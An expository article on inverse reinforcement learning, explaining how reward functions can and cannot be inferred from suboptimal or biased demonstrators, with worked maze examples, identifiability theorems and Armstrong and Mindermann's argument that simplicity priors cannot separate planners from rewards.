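# Inferring intended objectives from demonstrators who do not optimise them

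## What a learner tries to recover from a demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone wants from a record of what they did. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed it as extracting a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, from "observed, optimal behavior". The problem is of practical interest because many objectives are easier to act out than to write down. A driver balances speed against comfort and the distance to the car in front, but could hardly say how much weight each gets. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as an example of a task that a machine might learn by watching an expert.

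Assuming that demonstrators act optimally is a problem because people slip, misjudge and act on false beliefs. They may still be learning how the task works, and sometimes nobody has told them what the task is. A learner may still be able to infer something about the objective from their actions, but how much depends on what it assumes about them. Economists face the same question when they infer workers' preferences from the jobs they accept, as would anyone trying to teach a machine human values by having it observe people.

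### Situations, actions and rewards

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which a small maze can illustrate. The maze has a junction and two arms, with food at the end of one arm. A state is the place where the walker stands, and an action is a move: left, right, back, or stop. A transition rule fixes where each move leads. The reward function gives 1 for reaching the food and 0 for anything else. The food could be in either arm, so there are two candidate reward functions. These candidates, each with probability one half, form the task distribution, the set of tasks that might be the intended one.

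A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, for instance "at the junction, turn left nine times in ten". In longer tasks, a discount factor between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards.

A demonstration is the sequence of situations a demonstrator, human or program, encounters and the actions it takes. It doesn't include rewards, and Kang (2026) says in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that this omission is what makes the problem "inverse". In the maze, the learner sees the walker's route but not the food.

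### The objective and the skill

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes two things to learn from a demonstration, "how" the expert solves a task and "why" the expert behaves that way. To learn how, a learner can use behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrator. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) defines this training as minimising the sum of log(1/π(a | history)) over all recorded steps, where π is the policy being trained and a is the demonstrator's action. The sum has no reward term and is small when the policy gives high probability to the demonstrator's actions.

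A learner that copies need not know why the demonstrator acted, but it reproduces mistakes as faithfully as successes. If the walker takes the wrong arm one time in five, a perfect clone does too. A learner that has inferred the objective can compute its own route to the food, even in a maze with a different layout, and may outperform the person it watched. Inferring the objective is harder than copying, though, because even perfect behaviour is compatible with many reward functions, including one that gives zero everywhere and so makes every action optimal.

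A demonstration can reveal its objective even when the demonstrator fails to achieve it. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) describes an agent on a grid that tries to reach a yellow tile while avoiding red ones, in a wind that pushes it off course. The agent fails, but an onlooker can still guess the task from its moves. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reports an experiment on simulated pick-and-place tasks, with demonstrations in which the robot gestured toward the goal but never picked up or placed anything. On a normalised score of closeness to the goal, the method reached 0.822, compared with 0.903 for reinforcement learning with the true reward. Every imitation method scored zero or below, because the demonstrations contained no successful behaviour to copy.

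### How a demonstrator can miss the objective

*Getting to Know One Another* (2020), a study of human-robot collaboration, gives several reasons why expert demonstrations are suboptimal, including planning biases, attitudes to risk, false beliefs about the world and the wish to teach. For inference, it helps to group these reasons by how they affect the evidence a demonstration provides about the intended objective.

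Random error is the mildest kind. The walker knows where the food is and usually goes there, but occasionally she steps the other way for no reason related to the task. More demonstrations outweigh these slips.

Systematic bias does not average out over many demonstrations, because it skews choices in the same direction each time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full worth. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to her today. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, she prefers the $110 ($3.44 against $3.23 in present terms), but when day 30 arrives she switches to the $100. A learner that treats these reversals as noise will misjudge what she wants, however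 many it records.

A person can plan sensibly and still fail because of a false belief. The belief may be about a fact, as when a diner walks to a restaurant that has closed, or about how actions work. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, observe that people tend to underestimate inertia, and that someone who steers badly may be steering almost optimally for the physics she imagines. To infer her intention, the learner also has to infer what she believes about the physics.

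Some demonstrators are still learning, so their policy changes while the observer watches. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) mention a person labelling images who does not quite understand the instructions at first, and a listener who cannot know how much she likes a genre of music until she has tried it. The changes themselves are evidence about the demonstrator's objective. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer tries to find the reward function that explains each step from one policy to the next.

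An uninformed demonstrator lacks some or all of the information that defines the task. This differs from false belief because she need not believe anything untrue. She may also act as well as anyone could with what she knows, which is why Zisselman and colleagues, who hid part of the task from people operating a robot and playing videogames, still call them experts. Uninformed demonstrators often learn as they act, since the sensible response to not knowing the task is to explore.

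The last departure from optimal behaviour is deliberate and meant to teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compares cooking a chicken for dinner with cooking one in front of a novice. The teacher makes sure the novice sees her wash her hands thoroughly after she touches the raw meat. This wastes time if the goal is only to cook, but it is close to optimal for teaching because it gives the novice better evidence about what matters than efficient cooking would.

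### Where the assumptions enter

Bayes' rule turns behaviour into beliefs about the objective. With R for a candidate reward function,

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) P(R).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The learner computes the right-hand side for each candidate R, then divides by the total so the probabilities sum to one. P(R), the task distribution, is the probability the learner gave R before watching anything. P(behaviour | R), the likelihood, is the probability that this demonstrator would act this way if R were the objective.

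The likelihood contains every assumption about the demonstrator. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) use "planner" for the demonstrator's actual way of turning a reward function into a policy, including all its biases. The learner cannot observe the planner, so it must use a behavioural model instead, and any difference between the two is misspecification. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call the Bayesian problem ill-posed without such a model, because the likelihood is undefined until someone specifies how the demonstrator chooses.

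The most common behavioural model is the Boltzmann-rational one:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the demonstrator, Q is the value of an action under R, and β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows without limit she always takes the best action. In between, costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. Suppose that a single turn in the maze decides everything, with food worth 1 and an empty arm worth 0. A β of about 1.39 then makes the walker err 20% of the time. Triple the worth of the food, keep β as it was, and she errs only about 1.5% of the time.

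To find the probability of a whole demonstration, the learner usually multiplies the probabilities of the individual actions. This also assumes that the demonstrator's policy stays fixed and depends only on where she stands. Someone who turns back from an arm because she has just seen that it is empty violates this assumption. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) instead apply the exponential formula to entire routes, treating a demonstration as one choice from all the routes the person could have taken. They concede that the learner may get this set of options wrong, because nobody observes it.

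Jeon and colleagues derive this formula for a person who settles for a result within some margin of the best, assuming nothing else about her choices. A wider margin gives a smaller β. Economists reached the same rule from a different model, in which each option carries, besides its regular payoff, a private and momentary bonus that the observer cannot see, and the person always takes the option with the highest total. Kang proves that the two models predict exactly the same behaviour if the bonuses have a suitable distribution and the scales match. Under the first model, the 20% of wrong turns are lapses, whereas under the economists' model the walker made no errors and really did prefer the other arm at those moments. Because the predictions are identical, no number of recorded turns can show which interpretation is correct.

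A learner can draw different conclusions from the same demonstration depending on the likelihood it uses. In the model of Ho and colleagues, a teacher chooses a demonstration with probability proportional to P(R | demonstration) raised to a power α, where P(R | demonstration) is the belief that an ordinary observer would form from it. A larger α means she more strongly favours the demonstration that best separates the true objective from its rivals. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example in which one demonstration fits several policies equally well, so a standard learner gives them equal likelihood. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is teaching infers that she would have chosen a more informative route under most of those policies. It therefore becomes more confident in the policy that explains her choice, but this added confidence is only as justified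 as the assumption that she was teaching.

### One turn in a maze

Mutual information puts a number on how much behaviour reveals. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits: H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possibilities. Two equally likely places for the food make 1 bit. The mutual information between reward function and behaviour is

I(R; behaviour) = H(R) − H(R | behaviour),

the uncertainty before watching minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If it is zero then, as Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, point out, no observer can guess the goal better than chance from that behaviour alone. A positive figure is an upper limit, which an observer with little computing power may fail to reach.

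Here is what the first turn at the junction is worth for four demonstrators, if the learner knows which of them it is watching.

| Demonstrator | First turn leads to the food | Bits in the first turn | Probability of food on the left after a left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, never errs | always | 1 | 1 |
| Informed, errs at random | 80% of the time | 0.278 | 0.8 |
| Does not know where the food is | 50% of the time | 0 | 0.5 |
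| Informed, always turns the wrong way | never | 1 | 0 |

After one turn, the learner holds beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, which have an entropy of 0.722 bits, so the turn provides 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits of information. An error rate of one in five thus removes nearly three quarters of the information in a turn. A second, independent turn by the same walker, with the food in the same place, raises the total to only 0.46 bits.

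The walker who always goes wrong is as informative as the one who never does, provided that the learner knows her habit and treats each turn as evidence for the other arm. *Supervised Reward Inference* reports a similar result in simulation. Its method coped with very noisy behaviour, but did substantially better when behaviour was arbitrarily bad in a consistent way, so that each pattern of behaviour still corresponded to one reward. A learner that assumes competence gets no such benefit. Suppose it expects errors 20% of the time. After one of her turns it gives the wrong arm a probability of 0.8, and after five turns with the food in the same place the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the wrong arm, so it would have done better not to watch. For this reason, when the learner's model is wrong, Giles and Chan switch their measure of success from mutual information to the probability that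 the learner gives to the true reward function.

The uninformed walker's first turn carries no information about where the food is, because she would have made the same turn wherever it was. But suppose she can recognise food when she reaches it, searches one arm and then, if necessary, the other, and stops when she finds it. Her whole path then carries the full bit, because she stops where the food is. At the end of the first arm she saw whether the food was there, and what she did next depended on what she saw. If she could not recognise food and stopped wherever a coin toss sent her, her whole path would carry no information about the food's location either.

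Zisselman and colleagues represent this dependence as a chain from the task to what the demonstrator observes, then to her internal state, and then to her action. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, implies that her action cannot contain more information about the task than her observations or internal state do. Actions therefore carry information about a task only if the demonstrator received some information about it before or while acting. For example, the first trajectory of Giles and Chan's simulated learners, produced before they have received any reward, has zero mutual information with the reward function, and later trajectories can have more.

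The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A walker who knows where the food is may have only one corridor to walk down, or may not want observers to learn the location. Strouse and colleagues trained agents to hide their goal by penalising behaviour that carried information about it. The condition also covers only what an observer can learn from actions. A recording that happened to show the food would reveal its location regardless of who was walking. Some observers can't see the actions at all. For example, someone watching a robot move may not see the torques it applies to its joints. For such cases, Strouse and colleagues offer a second measure, the information about the goal in the agent's states alone, though it is harder to optimise than the information in the actions.

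### What theorems, experiments and field data can establish

A theorem can show that two objectives lead to the same behaviour, so no amount of data will separate them. If they lead to different behaviour, a theorem can show how many demonstrations are enough to tell them apart. These results hold for every demonstrator who meets the theorem's assumptions, but whether people meet them has to be tested empirically.

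Experiments can test, within limits, whether a learner has recovered the demonstrator's reward function. In a simulation, the researcher writes both the reward function and the bias, so can score the learner's answer against the truth. Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody has direct access to a real person's reward function, and because real people show a mixture of biases that no experimenter can assign. In a laboratory study with people, the researcher can tell participants what the goal is and pay them for reaching it, but they may also care about finishing early.

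Field data, such as physicians' treatment decisions or customers' purchases, record choices shaped by people's own objectives and biases, but never the objectives themselves. A researcher can check whether an inferred reward function predicts the next choice, but a function can pass this test and still be wrong about the objective. Evans and colleagues describe a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that infers that this person values smoking will still predict very well that he will smoke tomorrow.

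## Theory: what even perfect behaviour leaves undetermined

Suppose the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Suppose also that the learner knows this, knows where every action leads, and has watched long enough to know what she does in every situation. The learner still cannot work out her reward function, because many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal.

### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

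The crudest alternative is a constant reward function, such as the all-zero one mentioned earlier. Others come from doubling every reward in the true function or adding 5 to each. These changes do not affect the best course of action, as long as the demonstrator cannot end the task early. If she could, an extra 5 per step would give her a reason to prolong the task.

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is less obvious and causes more trouble. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and set

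r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and E averages over the places where the action might lead. Take the maze again, reduced to three places: the junction, the left arm and the right arm. The food in the left arm never runs out, and any move that ends there earns 1. Other moves earn 0, and γ is 0.5. Now let Φ be 4 in the right arm and 0 elsewhere. The values below assume that the walker acts as well as possible after the move.

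| Place and move | Reward | Value | Shaped reward | Shaped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, turn left | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Junction, turn right | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Left arm, stay | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Left arm, go back | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right arm, stay | 0 | 0.5 | −2 | −3.5 |
| Right arm, go back | 0 | 1 | −4 | −3 |

Under the shaped rewards, turning right at the junction gives twice the immediate reward of turning left. The walker still turns left, because after a right turn the shaping takes 4 off the reward for her next move, which at this discount factor exactly cancels the extra 2. In general, shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so it cannot change which action is best.

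### Which ambiguities a second environment can remove

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort these ambiguities by whether further observation could resolve them. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if the same policies are optimal under both in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transitions and discount factor. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that two functions are equivalent exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They call the ambiguity between equivalent functions representational, and include the constant reward function in this category because it is consistent with any behaviour in any number of environments. They require a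 learner to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

Experimental unidentifiability arises when the demonstrator's behaviour in a particular environment is optimal under two rewards that are not equivalent. Amin and Singh illustrate it with a grid in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. In one rearranged maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which roughly indicates their relative worth.

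An experimenter who could set the transitions at will would need only about log(d/ε) environments to recover the reward over d states to within ε, once the reward is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. First, the agent chooses between pairs of states in a knockout tournament that identifies the best and the worst. Then, in each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter halves the range of α after each choice to approach the value at which the agent is indifferent, where 1 − α equals the state's reward.

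Amin and Singh consider such power over an agent's surroundings unrealistic, so in their simulations the experimenter could only build walls on a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even with the best choice from a hundred random mazes and several algorithm settings, using a single maze left an average error above 5 on the worst square. Using several mazes together reduced the error, but how a learner should choose them is a separate problem.

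### What errors add

A faultless demonstrator in a fixed environment shows which action is best in each situation but not by how much. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator of the previous section shows more, because her errors become rarer as they become more costly. Taking logarithms of the Boltzmann formula gives

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

A walker who takes the wrong arm 20% of the time and one who takes it 1.5% of the time agree about which arm is better. If both have the same β, the difference between the arms matters about three times as much to the second walker. When several actions are available, the frequencies also show how a demonstrator ranks the worse ones, which a faultless demonstrator would never take.

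This is consistent with the earlier finding that an error rate of one in five removes nearly three quarters of the information in a turn, because that learner saw a single turn and already knew what the food was worth, while this one has unlimited recordings and is trying to learn its worth. The advantage also depends on errors that respond to the stakes. Someone who slips one time in five regardless of the stakes reveals no more about the strength of her preferences than someone who never slips. Since only the product of β and the value difference appears in the formula, the learner must also know β to tell a careful person from one who has strong preferences.

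Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what such a demonstrator leaves open. Their demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, equal to 1/β times the entropy of her choice at each step. The best policy is then the Boltzmann formula, with Q now including the future bonuses. They prove that a reward function produces an observed policy π if and only if it has the form

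r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where v can be any function of the state whatever. Each choice of v gives a different reward function, under which v(s) is the value of being in state s. Two such functions differ only by potential shaping.

Even perfect behaviour supplies too few numbers to determine the rewards. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. Behaviour supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, so the total is n fewer than needed. The three-place maze has six rewards but only three observed frequencies, which leaves three unknowns. Cao and colleagues trace the gap to Q, which combines the immediate reward with the worth of what comes later. Behaviour reveals differences in Q but not how Q divides into those two parts.

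In Kang's 2026 version of the theorem, two rewards lead to the same Boltzmann-type policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term. Kang credits it to both Cao and colleagues and the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who proved an equivalent result for their own models in 2002. The randomness guarantees that each reward has only one optimal policy, but Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) stress in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can still be optimal for more than one reward.

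### Separating now from later

Cao and colleagues show that two Boltzmann-type demonstrators with the same reward function can together determine it up to a constant, if they have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. The learner must know both discount factors and both sets of transitions. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test of whether the environments differ enough, which a computer can run before anyone collects a demonstration. The test stacks the transition tables of the two environments, weighted by their discount factors, into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, the number of independent equations it contains, is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states.

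The maze shows how demanding this is. Suppose someone blocks the entrance to the right arm, so that turning right leaves the walker at the junction. She would still mostly turn left. This rules out the shaped rewards in the table, since under them the best plan would be to turn right for ever, collecting 2 each time without the later deduction that offsets it. But the rank for the open and blocked mazes together is 4, and the test requires 5. A potential of −2 in the left arm and 0 elsewhere turns "1 for each move that ends in the left arm" into "2 for each move made from the left arm". Both rewards fit the walker's behaviour in both mazes, because blocking the right arm does not affect moves into or out of the left one.

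Two walkers in the open maze with different discount factors pass the test. A reward of 2 one step later is worth the same as 1 now only to a walker whose discount factor is 0.5, so a more patient walker would behave differently under the two reward functions.

Rolland and colleagues found that the rank condition held in all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments they tested, each with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held for a grid of 100 squares in which the demonstrators' moves went astray at two different rates. But meeting the condition may be of little practical use if the two environments are nearly alike, because small errors in the estimated policies then cause large errors in the inferred reward. The rank is also very sensitive to errors in estimated transitions, and Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version of the test for when transitions are estimated.

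Some rewards cannot be recovered from behaviour, however many demonstrators there are. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of everything else, including the demonstrator's actions. If sunny days make a person happier by a fixed amount whatever she does, she acts exactly as she would if she were indifferent to them. Their example from economics is a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates beyond its control. With 400 states, the test for recovering the reward requires a rank of 799, and observing two such firms gave a rank of only 552.

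The alternative to adding demonstrators is to assume more about the reward. Rolland and colleagues could recover the firm's reward exactly once they assumed that it was a weighted sum of output, capital and investment. Econometricians often fix the reward of one action in every situation in advance. Kang notes that in a well-known study of bus engines, that action was replacing the engine, and its cost was part of the model. A learner might instead assume that the reward depends only on the current state. Cao and colleagues show when this assumption is enough to identify the reward from one demonstrator, and the three-place maze meets their conditions. The learner would conclude that being in the left arm is worth 2 per move. That is correct if the walker enjoys being there but wrong if her reward comes on arrival, and her behaviour in this maze is consistent with both. Belomestny and colleagues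 use a least-squares rule to select one reward, which they describe as a representative of all the compatible ones.

### Situations the demonstrator never visits

The theorems of Cao and colleagues and of Rolland and colleagues assume that the learner knows the policy in every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) drop that assumption in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and allow infinitely many states and actions. They prove that, for a Boltzmann-type demonstrator with a fixed starting point and a fixed environment, two rewards produce the same distribution of recordings exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and arbitrary changes to rewards in situations that never occur.

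This demonstrator takes every action with some probability, so the only situations that never occur are those she could not reach from her starting point. A faultless demonstrator leaves many more situations unobserved. If the walker starts at the junction, she goes left and stays there, and the learner never sees what she would do in the right arm. It can infer only that nothing there was worth the detour. Errors help here too, because they take the demonstrator to places she would otherwise avoid, although a short record may contain few or no such visits.

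Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show how fast the learner can estimate the identifiable part of the reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, with each direction of error weighted by how strongly it affects behaviour. More data do not reduce the error in directions that do not affect behaviour. These directions are the same whatever the true weights are, so an analyst who knows the environment can work out in advance which combinations of features a study could never measure.

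### Using the inferred reward somewhere new

This ambiguity matters only when conditions change, since every compatible reward leads to the same policy in the original environment, and a learner that only has to reproduce the behaviour there can use any of them. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a rule fitted to people's past decisions will fail when government policy changes, because people adapt how they make decisions to the new conditions. Predicting how they will adapt requires knowing what they want.

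The blocked maze shows how badly a compatible reward can do. A learner that has seen only the open maze, and happens to settle on the shaped rewards in the table, will make a robot push at the blocked entrance forever. This earns 0 under the true reward, while turning left would have earned 2. It happens because the learner attached its rewards to moves, and "turn right" no longer leads where it did. If the shaping term had depended on where each move ended, the extra reward for turning right would have disappeared when the entrance was blocked.

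Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the compatible set and plan as if it were true, without estimating the loss if it is wrong. They propose choosing the policy whose worst loss over all the compatible rewards is smallest, and they call that loss the uninformativeness of the data for the purpose at hand. Suppose the only candidates in the blocked maze were the original and the shaped rewards. Always turning left would lose 2 if the shaped rewards were the true ones, and always turning right would lose 2 if the original ones were. Tossing a coin between the two plans has an expected loss of 1 in either case, and no policy has a smaller worst-case expected loss. If a loss of 1 is too much, the learner needs more evidence before it acts.

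Sometimes the ambiguity does no harm even in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with two demonstrators leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment if and only if a demonstrator there would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this on a grid where a random wind pushes the agent. No number of demonstrators could identify the reward, but after four, each in a different distribution of winds, the learner could plan optimally for winds it had not seen. Among the investing firms, the two with slightly volatile productivity (0.02 and 0.04 on the model's scale) were likewise enough to predict the best investments of a third whose volatility was 0.6. When the condition fails, at least one compatible reward leads to suboptimal behaviour in the new environment, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations whether it has chosen such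 a reward.

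## Theory: when the learner does not know how the demonstrator chooses

The theorems of the previous section assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns a reward function into behaviour, whether she acts optimally or follows the Boltzmann formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They prove that a learner that knows nothing about the demonstrator's planner cannot rule out any reward function, however long it watches. They also argue that the usual remedy, a preference for simple explanations, does not help.

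### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which maps any reward function to a policy. A planner-reward pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume that the learner already knows π, and so knows what the person would do in any situation. The learner then only has to decompose π into a planner and a reward.

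A learner that does not know how the demonstrator chooses cannot infer the reward function from the policy alone. For any reward function R and any policy π, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so R is compatible with π.

For example, a person might choose each evening to exercise if she is rested and to watch television if she is tired. Each row below explains this behaviour perfectly.

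| Pair | Tired, television | Tired, exercise | Rested, television | Rested, exercise | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores the rewards and follows her policy |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Weak-willed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Takes the best action when rested, the worst when tired |
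| Weak-willed, reversed | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | Takes the best action when tired, the worst when rested |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. Anyone can construct them for any policy without knowing anything else about the person. In an example this small, the greedy pair looks sensible, since she may like resting when she is tired. But applied to her whole life, it implies that she wanted everything she did, including every mistake.

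A machine built to help her would act differently depending on which row it assumed. If she is weak-willed, it should encourage her to exercise on evenings when she is tired. Under the reversed pair, she would rather watch television every evening and exercises when rested only because she chooses badly. Under the indifferent pair, it doesn't matter what the machine does.

Observing her in more environments does not help here, although it resolved some of the ambiguity about faultless demonstrators. Amin and Singh could learn from a rearranged maze because they knew that the agent would still take the best route. When the planner is unknown, every new environment adds columns to the table, and all five explanations can be extended to cover them.

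### How badly a learner can do

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that the learner also cannot solve the problem by looking for a policy that does reasonably well under all the candidate reward functions. The theorem comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that observe their rewards but cannot trust them. In one of its examples, a household robot finds that its reward sensor malfunctions under the shower and gives the highest possible reading. If the true reward could be related to the reading in any way, the robot cannot tell whether the false reading is the one it gets in the shower or the one it gets for baking cakes.

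Their measure of failure is regret, the difference between the reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could earn. The proof pairs each true reward function R, with values from 0 to 1, with its reversal 1 − R. Some form of corruption makes the sensor readings identical in the two cases, so the robot behaves identically too. If it collects a total of G over t steps under R, it collects t − G under the reversal. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect under R. The best possible total under the reversal is then t − m, and the two regrets are

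M − G under R, and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m under the reversal.

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy under R, so we get the theorem by choosing the R for which it is largest. Whatever policy the robot follows, its worst-case regret is at least half the greatest regret possible.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the unknown planner takes the place of the faulty sensor. Suppose a machine must choose between two activities for the woman in the example this evening, one worth 1 to her and the other 0. Tossing a coin loses one half on average. As in the blocked maze, no policy has a lower worst-case loss, even if it uses everything the machine knows about her past evenings.

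Everitt and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising, since allowing every form of corruption leaves no connection between what the robot observes and what is true. The bound also concerns the worst case over all reward functions, including very contrived ones. A learner with reason to think some explanations more probable than others, perhaps because they are simpler, could do better on average.

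### The argument that simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A learner that prefers simple hypotheses can give a hypothesis with a complexity of K bits an initial weight proportional to 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the weight.

No compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy, because adding one instruction, "run this planner on this reward", to a program that outputs the pair makes it output the policy. The degenerate pairs are hardly longer than the policy. The indifferent pair consists of the policy, an instruction to ignore the input and a reward of zero. The greedy pair consists of the policy, an instruction to give 1 whenever an action matches it, and a short loop that finds the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair is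 the greedy pair with two minus signs added. All three are therefore within a constant number of bits, c, of the shortest compatible pair.

A similar trick applies to the true pair. The reversed planner −p flips the sign of every reward it receives and then plans exactly as p would. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so if the pair (p, R) is compatible with someone's policy, (−p, −R) is too. Flipping two signs takes very few instructions, so the two pairs have nearly the same complexity, even though their reward functions are opposites.

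These results depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true planner-reward pair and every other pair takes an enormous program. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if the operations described above never add more than c bits, and reasonable if c seems intuitively low enough. Their two propositions about degenerate and reversed pairs then follow almost immediately. It is plausible that ordinary languages are reasonable in this sense, because finding the highest-scoring action in them takes a loop, a comparison and a stored value.

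The size of c still matters. When Armstrong and Mindermann submitted *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, a reviewer complained that the constant in that version could be large and asked for an upper bound. Weights halve with every bit, so a difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of 1,024. If c is 10, the proposition about reversal is consistent with a learner that favours either the true pair or the reversed pair by 1,024 to 1. Observation cannot change the initial odds, because the two pairs predict the same behaviour.

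To show that simplicity misleads the learner, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the pair a sensible person would endorse to be substantially more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is and argue for this informally. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because under the indifferent and greedy pairs nobody ever makes a mistake, and under the anti-greedy pair every action is an equally bad mistake.

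They add that human judgements about rationality depend on who is judging. Psychologists found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Others found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A sensible decomposition would therefore contain information about both the person who made it and the person observed. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, without finding one. The most explicit attempt, economists' theory of revealed preference, assumes that people behave rationally, but someone who fails to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail.

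Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that penalising slow programs makes little difference, even though the greedy planner seems to run the whole policy again for every action it considers. The indifferent planner is as fast as the policy, and a greedy planner with access to the reward function's program can recognise the policy inside it and run that directly. Requiring only the planner, or only the reward, to be simple fails because each degenerate pair already has one very simple half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs but allows mixtures of them, such as a planner that ignores rewards in half of all situations and is greedy in the rest.

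### Would the same argument defeat physics?

One reply is that the same reasoning would imply that a preference for simplicity cannot lead physicists to the laws of nature, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws, and the laws turn the conditions into later events much as a planner turns a reward function into a policy. Physics also has degenerate pairs. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a single law that lists everything that ever happens, or the conditions could be the whole list and the laws could do nothing. The informal arguments for the conjecture also apply to physics. The universe is complicated, its laws contain information beyond the actual events because they imply what would have happened under other conditions, and physicists are still looking for them after centuries of work.

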